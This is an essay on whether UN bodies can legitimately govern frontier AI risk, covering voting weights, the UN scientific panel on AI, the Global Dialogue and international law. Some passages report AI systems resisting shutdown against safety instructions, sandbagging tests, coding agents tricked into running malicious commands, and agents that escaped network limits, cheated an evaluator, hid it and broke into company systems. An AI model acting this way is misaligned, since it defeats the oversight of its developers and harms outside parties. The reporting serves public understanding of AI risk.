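These figures treat a government's vote as the vote of everyone it governs. That assumption is weak even for a democracy, where nearly half the voters may have wanted another government and few chose a party for its views on AI. It is much weaker for North Korea, whose 27 million people had no say in co-sponsoring the Russian draft. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Its criteria are open to dispute. For example, it counts India as an autocracy, though India holds competitive national elections. Without India, the figure would be about 54%.

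Ignoring the votes of autocracies would take away the only representative their people have in the Assembly, however bad. An autocrat may also share the public's interest in not dying in a catastrophe, so his vote against a dangerous technology may be a fair guide to what the public would want. His vote is a poorer guide when he stands to gain from the technology, for instance by using AI to watch dissidents.

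Other people have no vote at the UN. Taiwan has about 23 million people, an elected government and the factories that make most of the world's most advanced computer chips. In 1971, the Assembly's resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled the representatives of the government in Taipei. Beijing argues that this settled Taiwan's status as part of China. The United States and others reply that the resolution dealt only with who represents China and never mentions Taiwan. Either way, Taiwan would have no vote on a UN text about advanced chips, though such a text could hardly work without Taiwan's cooperation.

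Taiwan can follow UN rules without a seat. It adopted the UN's two main human rights covenants into its own law in 2009, although the UN would not accept its ratification. But it has no say in making those rules, and Beijing can hardly claim to speak for voters in Taiwan who never elected it.

The companies that build frontier AI have no vote either. They can protect their interests without one by lobbying their home governments, and their owners and employees are already citizens of states that vote, so giving companies votes would count those people twice. But a handful of executives decide what to train and when to release it, and many of the governments the Assembly addresses have no authority over them. A UN body needs to question companies because they know things it doesn't, but that knowledge doesn't justify giving them a vote.

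### Should everyone affected have a say?

An old maxim of Roman law holds that what touches all should be approved by all. Its modern version, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why Australians might object to having no part in American decisions about AI, and why states without nuclear weapons might reasonably vote on how nuclear-armed states command their weapons.

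In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin started from the problem that a group can't settle by vote who its voters are, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. He found that the most obvious version of giving the vote to those affected is circular. Suppose a village votes on whether to allow blasting at a quarry, and a landslide could reach the next village too. If only the people actually affected may vote, the neighbors have a claim to vote only if the blasting goes ahead, but whether it goes ahead may depend on whether they vote.

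Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any outcome of any possible proposal might affect. He accepted that this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. Since that is hardly practical, he also considered substitutes, such as limiting what a group may decide without outsiders or making it compensate the outsiders it harms.

Critics complain that Goodin's principle makes nearly everyone a voter on trivial matters, but this objection is unusually easy to answer for frontier AI risk, because an AI catastrophe could reach nearly everyone. Compensation is a harder alternative to defend, because a company can pay for a hacked website but not for the deaths of a large part of humanity, and it might not exist afterwards to pay anything. For the worst outcomes, that leaves either giving outsiders a say or limiting what a country may do without them.

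Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known objection to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. If four men propose marriage to a woman, her answer deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries, because the decision is hers. An American company might likewise say that whether to train a model on its own computers is its own decision, even if the result affects others.

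The reply is that the suitors have no right to her hand, so she does not wrong the ones she refuses. But people have a right not to be killed, and a developer who exposes them to a serious chance of death is using more than its own property. This suggests that an outsider's claim to a say becomes stronger as the danger becomes graver and harder to avoid, though it doesn't show that every outsider should have an equal vote on every model.

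Some philosophers prefer a narrower principle, that only the people a rule binds should have a say in it. On this view, developers and their governments would have a strong claim to a say in forbidding an AI system, because they would have to obey. The rest of the world would have little claim to a say in allowing one, because permission requires nothing of them. That seems backwards for a catastrophic risk, since people the permission doesn't bind could lose the most.

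### The case for equal votes

If everyone's life is at stake, each person seems to deserve an equal say, and one vote per state is a poor way to provide it. The defense of sovereign equality is that people in small countries need more protection than their numbers would give them. Tuvalu shares the risk but has no frontier AI company to regulate, no large market to close to foreign products and no army. Its vote is one of the few ways it can make the states that host AI companies listen.

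Weighting votes by population would also help the wrong states if the aim is to restrain those that create the danger. The United States and China now have two of the 193 votes, or 1%, but would have about 21% under this system. India would also gain greatly, and most small states would have almost no influence on the result.

But a small state's vote protects its people only if the government casts it for them. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) compared American aid with the Assembly votes of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002, and found strong evidence that aid had bought support. The government of a small, poor state may sell its vote cheaply, and a developer's home state could afford many such votes. The defense also works better for recommendations than for binding decisions. Letting governments with 9% of humanity pass a text that urges restraint does little harm,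 but letting them accept a catastrophic risk for the other 91% would be much harder to justify.

### Weighted votes and a parliament

Several proposals compromise between equal votes and votes by population. In *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013), the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed weighting each state's vote by the average of its share of the members' population, its share of payments to the UN budget, and its equal share as one of 193 members. This gives the United States roughly (4 + 22 + 0.5) / 3, or 9%, and China (17 + 20 + 0.5) / 3, or about 12.5%. Tuvalu would have about 0.17%, a third of its present weight but far more than it would have if votes were allocated by population alone.

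The formula is simple, but it gives states more weight for being rich enough to pay. The two main hosts of frontier AI would have about the same combined weight as they would if votes were weighted by population. The formula would also require a Charter amendment, so small states would have to vote to reduce their own weight.

The EU counts both states and people. Most EU laws need the votes of 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of its population. A similar rule at the UN would stop a majority of tiny states from outvoting most of humanity and a few very populous states from deciding alone.

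The drawback of a double majority is that it is harder to reach than a single one, and whom this helps depends on what happens if a vote fails. Companies may currently build any AI system that national law allows, so requiring a double majority to *forbid* a system would protect developers whenever the vote failed. If states had already banned a class of systems, requiring a double majority to *authorize* an exception would protect the people at risk. But a rule so strict that no exception could pass would also keep useful systems from people who want them.

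A UN parliamentary assembly would add representatives who do not answer to governments. Campaigners have proposed starting with members of national parliaments and moving to direct elections later, as the European Parliament did in 1979. The General Assembly could set up an advisory version without amending the Charter, because Article 22 lets it create subsidiary bodies. Opposition politicians could then put on record that their government's vote on AI did not represent the whole country.

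In an autocracy, however, the government would probably choose the members, and a large autocracy would have many seats if they were allocated by population. Capping the seats of large countries would reduce that problem but make citizens' votes unequal again. Direct elections would help only where people could vote freely, and Buchanan and Keohane's doubt about global democracy would still apply. An advisory assembly would also have no more power over AI companies than the General Assembly that created it.

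## The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts the Assembly had appointed, told every government that AI may lead to catastrophe. Neither of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions had mentioned that possibility. The panel cannot permit or forbid anything, but its members know far more about the danger than most diplomats do. This raises the question of whether they should decide how much danger is acceptable.

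### How the Assembly chose 40 experts

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's rules. Members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they represent neither their governments nor their employers. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for it to appoint. He had to consider expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to anyone a government nominated. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

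The panel drew more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). Its 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have the maximum of two members, while France, Russia and the United Kingdom, the other permanent members of the Security Council, have one each. China and the United States, which host nearly all the leading AI developers, therefore have a tenth of the seats, compared with about 1% of the votes in the General Assembly.

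Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to disclose them. But the UN General Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it did not say what should happen if a conflict was serious. It barred UN staff from the panel but not industry employees, so two employees of the same AI company could serve at once.

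The panel summarizes existing research on civilian AI. It runs no experiments, and the Assembly gave it no power to make a company hand over data or open a model for inspection. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which it presents at the annual Global Dialogue, and shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its two co-chairs may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

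### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed everyone on the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2 (Paraguay and the United States), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members, or 37%, recorded no vote.

Some delegations may have been absent, and some may have preferred not to take sides. Others may have lost their vote under Article 19 of the Charter, which applies to members that owe two full years of contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit. The missing votes did not affect the result, since the 117 supporters would have won even if all 72 had voted no.

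The American representative had asked for the recorded vote and objected, in remarks quoted by the UN, that the panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

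The objection is weak as a point about legal competence, because the Charter lets the Assembly start studies and a panel that summarizes research regulates nobody. It makes more sense as a prediction that the panel's findings would become an argument for giving the UN more power, and the panel has since given that prediction some support. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. That premise is an opinion about who should be in charge, which no experiment could establish, and the United States had already rejected it in February.

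Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that, "based on available information", this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one candidate without rejecting the other 39. Each panel member has promised not to take instructions from any government, but outsiders have little way of checking whether they keep that promise.

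Several other states replied to the American objection or said what they wanted from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI's future. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other states, said the panel's independence would be essential to its legitimacy. The United Kingdom agreed and asked the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

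### What the panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It plans a comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One route is misuse, if AI gives untrained people the skills to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. The other is loss of control. The panel found that no reliable methods yet exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

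The panel also found weaknesses in safeguards. Some leading developers restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognize a test and may deliberately do worse on it, so reassuring results are hard to trust. Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Developers have almost no control over misuse once they publish a model for anyone to download. They have the most control when they keep the model on their own servers, but the panel judged even that control "currently insufficient".

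The panel did not say how likely a catastrophe is, but it did set out economic forecasts, ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines took over nearly all work. It said only two things about people using AI to help start a pandemic, that AI is reducing the expertise required and that scientists still understand the extent of the risk poorly.

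It is also hard to tell how much the members disagreed. They described the report as a "broad consensus" and said that nobody was expected to endorse every point. But at the launch, according to the UN's transcript, Ressa called it the floor of the panel's concern and the minimum on which all the members agreed. She explained that forty scientists who have to agree move toward the center rather than toward the most alarming claim.

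Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document. They wanted it to set out competing views and say how strong the evidence was for each. That would be especially useful for frontier AI risk. If half the members thought a catastrophe very unlikely and the other half thought it more likely than not, governments would need to know about that disagreement, and a statement both halves could sign would omit it.

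### The brief on agents that broke out

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined one incident in detail. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel, no human directed the individual steps.

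The brief's main addition to the July report was a real case. Bengio said that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, was capable enough to pursue that goal, and ran somewhere that let it do so. All three conditions, he said, had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would keep control. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a theme Bengio took to the Security Council two days later.

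The brief was also more direct about disagreement among experts. In their critique of the brief, Tucker and colleagues quoted the panel as writing that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of its likelihood exists.

Their dispute with the panel was partly about what had happened. The panel wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to help other agents. Tucker and colleagues thought this attributed motives to software that has none. In their view, the agents did what their makers had built them to do, and took harmful shortcuts because OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. This may well be a better description, but a program that breaks into other companies' computers whenever its permitted options run out is just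 as dangerous without motives.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

At the July launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. The question came soon after one government had blocked two frontier models worldwide. According to Tucker and colleagues, the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic, another American developer, disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June and reversed the order after 18 days.

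According to the UN's transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences, such as values and wishes, and said that mixing the two distorts the truth. He said recommendations would therefore politicize the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, as IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) also reported.

The first part of this seems right. Suppose an engineer tells the villagers that blasting at the quarry has a 1-in-200 chance of burying their houses. A man who works at the quarry and a woman who has just built a house below it may both believe the engineer and still disagree about whether to allow the blasting. Knowing more about the rock won't settle their disagreement. They would have to agree on what the jobs are worth, who should bear the danger, and how much danger one neighbor may impose on another, and the engineer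 is no better placed to judge those things than they are.

Likewise, evidence of danger does not by itself justify a ban. As Bengio said, science can't guarantee that AI will be safe. It can't guarantee that the next airliner will land safely either, yet few people want to ban flying. Banning AI for lack of a guarantee requires a further premise about how much unproven danger is too much. That premise is easy to accept when the harm might be human extinction, but it is a moral premise, and the panel's members have no better claim to judge it than anyone else.

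Experts often decide what risks are acceptable. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines knowing that a few patients will die of the side effects. They have that power because a legislature gave it to them, usually with a standard to apply, and the legislature can take it back. Their expertise is a reason to choose them, but the delegation entitles them to decide. Nobody has delegated such a power to the panel, and the General Assembly had none to delegate. The panel's members also cannot claim to speak for the public. They serve in their personal capacity, which protects them from government pressure but means that they represent only themselves.

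The second part of Bengio's argument, that scientists can keep values out of the evidence, is more doubtful. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state a probability and let other people decide what to do.

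The panel could not use Jeffrey's solution because it had no probability to state. It had to decide which claims had enough support to go into the report, and Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. That rule is sensible only if a false alarm would be a worse mistake than missing a real danger. Either way, the members made a value judgment, and readers of the report see only the result of that judgment.

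Values also affected what the panel chose to write about. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that it gave catastrophic risk more prominence than the everyday harms of existing AI without explaining why, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. They did not question anyone's integrity, but they wanted the panel to publish its reasons. In places, the panel went beyond description. It wrote that the shift to AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and both statements read as advice.

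Other critics wanted much more advice. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credited the panel with confronting the concentration of AI in a few companies, but faulted it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organization, compared the panel's hands-off approach to Pontius Pilate's. These complaints are about the mandate, since the Assembly told the panel not to prescribe. But the critics are right that withholding advice has consequences, because companies keep deciding for themselves what to build while governments wait.

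So scientists can describe a danger without ruling on whether people should accept it, provided that they are open about the judgments they made. Their description still changes governments' position. When António Guterres launched the report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and left what to do about it to "all of us" (UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). A government that lets its companies carry on after July 2026 has been warned. That makes it more responsible for the outcome, but doesn't mean that the people at risk have consented.

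### The climate panel's alternative

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's best-known scientific panel, works differently. Two UN agencies created it in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present.

The AI panel's design gives its members more independence from states than the IPCC's does. Tucker and colleagues considered government approval of summaries the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and in July they could not tell whether governments would also filter what the AI panel wrote. In September, the panel stated that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary. If the AI panel's brief had needed line-by-line government approval, American diplomats could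 have contested every sentence about OpenAI.

Governments still influence the AI panel in other ways. The Assembly appoints the members and decides whether the panel continues. The panel also depends on donors. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry, supported the preliminary report. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions attached, or its members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Either system would have helped answer Ukraine's complaint.

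Line-by-line approval should make states more committed to a report, because a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence it has approved. No government has approved anything in the AI panel's report, and the United States objects to the panel itself. But the climate panel's experience suggests that approval produces only shallow commitment. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Accepting the summary's wording had not committed them to acting on it or even praising it.

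For frontier AI, independence is probably worth more than that kind of commitment. The technology changes within months, and the governments with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding host the companies the panel has to write about. States could still respond without editing the panel's work, for example by saying publicly which findings they reject and why. The General Assembly could ask them to do this when it reviews the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, though it could also decide then to close the panel.

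## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, which also set up the panel. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss what to do about AI. Every UN member can attend, so almost everyone exposed to frontier AI risk has a government that could take part. But the Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to decide anything, and the main document from its first session was a summary by two ambassadors.

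### What the Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly described the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN event. Participants hear the panel's report and discuss seven themes: safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, AI's effects on society, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source AI. Catastrophic risk is not a separate theme, but it fits easily under safe systems or human oversight.

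For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not require other governments to vote on the summary or approve its wording, so the summary carries less authority than an Assembly recommendation.

For the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on digital technology. The Assembly plans that review for the session that begins in September 2027. The co-chairs will be the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 47,000 people, according to the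 United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Diplomats considered stronger endings while negotiating the resolution in 2025. The second revision of their draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, differs from the third and fourth revisions and the adopted text on two relevant points.

| Version | What the words "non-military domain" apply to | What states would produce on AI governance |
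|---|---|---|
| Second revision | The Global Digital Compact | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision | The resolution | An Assembly resolution, before the review |
| Fourth revision | The resolution and everything the panel and Dialogue do | A negotiated declaration that companies and others could endorse |
| Adopted text | The resolution and everything the panel and Dialogue do | "Common understandings", as an input to the review |

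An Assembly resolution would at least have been a recommendation. The adopted text names no document, and it replaces the fourth revision's "negotiations" with "consultations". If the co-chairs take "agree" to mean that every government must consent, one government could block any common understanding. The Assembly could still adopt any text it chose during the review, by a vote if necessary.

It is unclear how long the Dialogue will last. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), thought its mandate allowed only one more meeting. The resolution provides for the Dialogue to meet "annually" but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. Under its last paragraph, the Assembly "may" consider during the review whether the terms of reference should continue, where the second revision had "shall".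 Read literally, the resolution keeps the Dialogue going unless the Assembly ends it, but someone would still have to find it a venue and funding.

### What the military exclusion removes

The 2024 resolutions on civilian AI excluded military uses, but only from their own scope. Resolution 79/325 also excludes them from the work of two continuing bodies, the panel and the Dialogue. The second revision of the draft contained no such limit, so the Dialogue could arguably have taken up military AI. The third revision said that the resolution "does not touch" the subject, which still left room for argument, because a body can discuss things that its founding text doesn't mention. The fourth revision applied the exclusion explicitly to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording.

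The exclusion takes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command off the agenda. It also splits the discussion of models that have both civilian and military users. In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered the US government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Dialogue isn't supposed to consider whether a company may refuse a military use of its model, although this is an important question about safeguards. A government could also move a dangerous project out of the Dialogue's reach by giving it to the defense ministry, even though losing control of a military system would be at least as bad as losing control of a civilian one.

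The panel has accepted the limit, and its July report notes that military AI and lethal autonomous weapons fall outside its mandate, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Speakers at the Dialogue were less careful to observe it. Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, and Pakistan's delegate asked for human oversight in both "civilian and security" uses. The exclusion may therefore restrict what the co-chairs can put in the common understandings of 2027 more than it restricts what speakers say at the Dialogue.

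### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Either figure is far higher than the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023.

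Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He can hardly have meant this literally, since UN members could all take part when the Assembly adopted its AI resolutions. But most members had no place in the smaller groups that had led the discussion until then.

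The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so they don't represent the public. Still, the split is a reason to be cautious about letting governments decide on frontier AI risk for the world, because many of them seem to worry more about missing out on AI than about the harm it might do.

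The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. It took part even though Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

States disagreed about safety most clearly in a session on the second morning. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session, shows that they disagreed about who should write safety rules and whether those rules should be binding.

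Pakistan's delegate said that a few states and firms were setting the standards for trustworthy AI, through national institutes in which most of the world has no voice. Pakistan wanted states to write safety norms together at the UN, as equals. A British minister instead described the work of her country's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and its growing network of partner institutes. Australia wanted to build on existing work, such as that of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). France took a middle position, listing work by the G7 and other groups but wanting UN organizations to play a leading part in drawing up common safety standards. It also wanted models to be independently evaluated before release.

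The institutes know how to test a frontier model, and a UN committee would take years to learn. But a country that had no part in designing a test has to trust the result, and tests can miss what matters to that country. The session's Costa Rican co-chair noted, for example, that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text.

Bangladesh went furthest on binding rules, asking for a framework that combined "binding legal obligations with ethical standards". Japan promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that about 70 countries and regions support. Brazil wanted the UN to have a central role, but with each state keeping the right to regulate AI in its own way. An EU data protection official compared AI to civil aviation, which is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for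 technology, said that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform" and that it aimed to connect national approaches.

The United States and China have the most influence over frontier AI, but no official from either country spoke in the morning session on its safety, and neither did anyone from a leading AI developer. China's ambassador had spoken the day before, but about the gap between rich and poor countries. The co-chairs called on Botswana, Togo, Oman and Iran, but nobody came to the lectern. A speaker from an Indian research center said he was replacing a colleague who could not get a visa in time.

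Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, had hoped that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online. San Francisco is where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. In Geneva they signed nothing. The co-chairs published a summary that listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

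- AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging effects that people must weigh against it.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and money decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four points mentions catastrophe or loss of control, although the panel had warned about both, and none contains a prohibition. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions, including bans on social scoring, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. A list on which 163 delegations seem to converge will tend to leave out whatever some of them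 dislike.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's Chinese service reported that more than 250 people attended from governments, companies, safety institutes and other organizations. At the end, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

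According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do this alone. This goes well beyond the summary from Geneva. But under the Charter the Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrator, and he can't make states negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold states to the deadline.

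Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. Representation does count in its favor, but Buchanan and Keohane's standard also requires an institution to deliver benefits and be accountable for its actions. Guterres himself said in the same conversation that the institutions created after the Second World War are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies.

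The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, centers on a more modest request. Xinhua reported that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. That investment could make people safer, because a country that can test a model need not rely on the seller's claims, but it would not restrain the developer. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

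Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could write such a condition into its own law without asking the UN. But a company might give up a market of fewer than 300,000 people rather than accept the condition, and cutting off access at home wouldn't stop an attack from abroad.

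The day after the summit, the Assembly's Second Committee split 79 to 57 over Russia's much milder draft on AI, a bad sign for a framework within a year. The timing is slightly more encouraging, since the deadline falls during the session when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. If enough states wanted to, they could use that review to begin negotiations.

### What a framework would need

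The Dialogue could not run such a framework in its present form. It would need at least the following:

1. A mandate to negotiate a text. The co-chairs can consult governments, but they can't draft a treaty on their own authority.

2. Shared definitions. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates told the Geneva session that "high-risk AI" doesn't mean the same thing to any two regulators. An executive at Infosys, an Indian technology company, gave an example from his own work. Under an ISO standard, transparency means that a company can explain how its model reaches a result, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence.

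3. Access to models before their release. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days of early access, but only if they want to. No UN body has even that.

4. A duty to report accidents. The Emirati adviser pointed out that no such duty exists across borders, so the same failure can happen again in another country before its regulators hear of the first one.

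5. Somebody who decides whether a model is safe enough, and a rule for how they vote. The Dialogue has no voting procedure because it has nothing to vote on.

6. A cost for ignoring the decision. President Macron of France suggested one in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, when he proposed that companies should have to accept agreed safety principles before they can enter a market.

7. Staff and a budget. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited donors to help.

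8. A rule for models with both civilian and military uses, so that a government can't exempt a model by giving it to the army.

States could supply the definitions and the accident reports fairly soon. At the Geneva session, the Costa Rican co-chair proposed shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting. It is much harder to agree on a power to examine a model or stop its release, because the United States would have to accept it. The same American executive order rules out mandatory licensing even at home.

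### The Lotus principle

International law has traditionally assumed that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit, which is known as the Lotus principle. Many people might instead expect a company to need permission for work that may endanger the whole world.

The name comes from the French steamer *Lotus*, which collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, in 1926, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that because the collision had happened on the high seas, Turkey had to show that international law gave it the right to prosecute. Turkey replied that it needed no such right as long as no rule prohibited the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, split six to six and decided for Turkey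 on its president's casting vote. The court wrote that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

At present, a UN permit to build a frontier model would therefore only permit what is already lawful, and the United States and China remain legally free to build one without the Dialogue's approval.

Lawyers have doubted the principle ever since, and states later reversed the result in the case. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute after such a collision. That change doesn't refute the general principle, but it shows that states disliked how the judges applied it.

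Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen raised a more relevant doubt in 1996, in his dissent from the International Court's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. He observed that the judges of 1927 had not had in mind a world in which one state could wipe out itself and all the others, and he did not think that sovereignty, as they understood it, could include a right to do that. His argument carries over to any technology that could kill most of humanity, though AI's effects are much less well understood than a bomb's, so somebody would first have to show that the danger is real and serious enough.

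Judge Bruno Simma raised another problem in 2010, when the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. He thought his colleagues had treated "not prohibited" as "permitted", when the law may merely tolerate an act or have no rule about it. If Simma was right, the lack of a ban on frontier AI isn't evidence that the world has approved of it.

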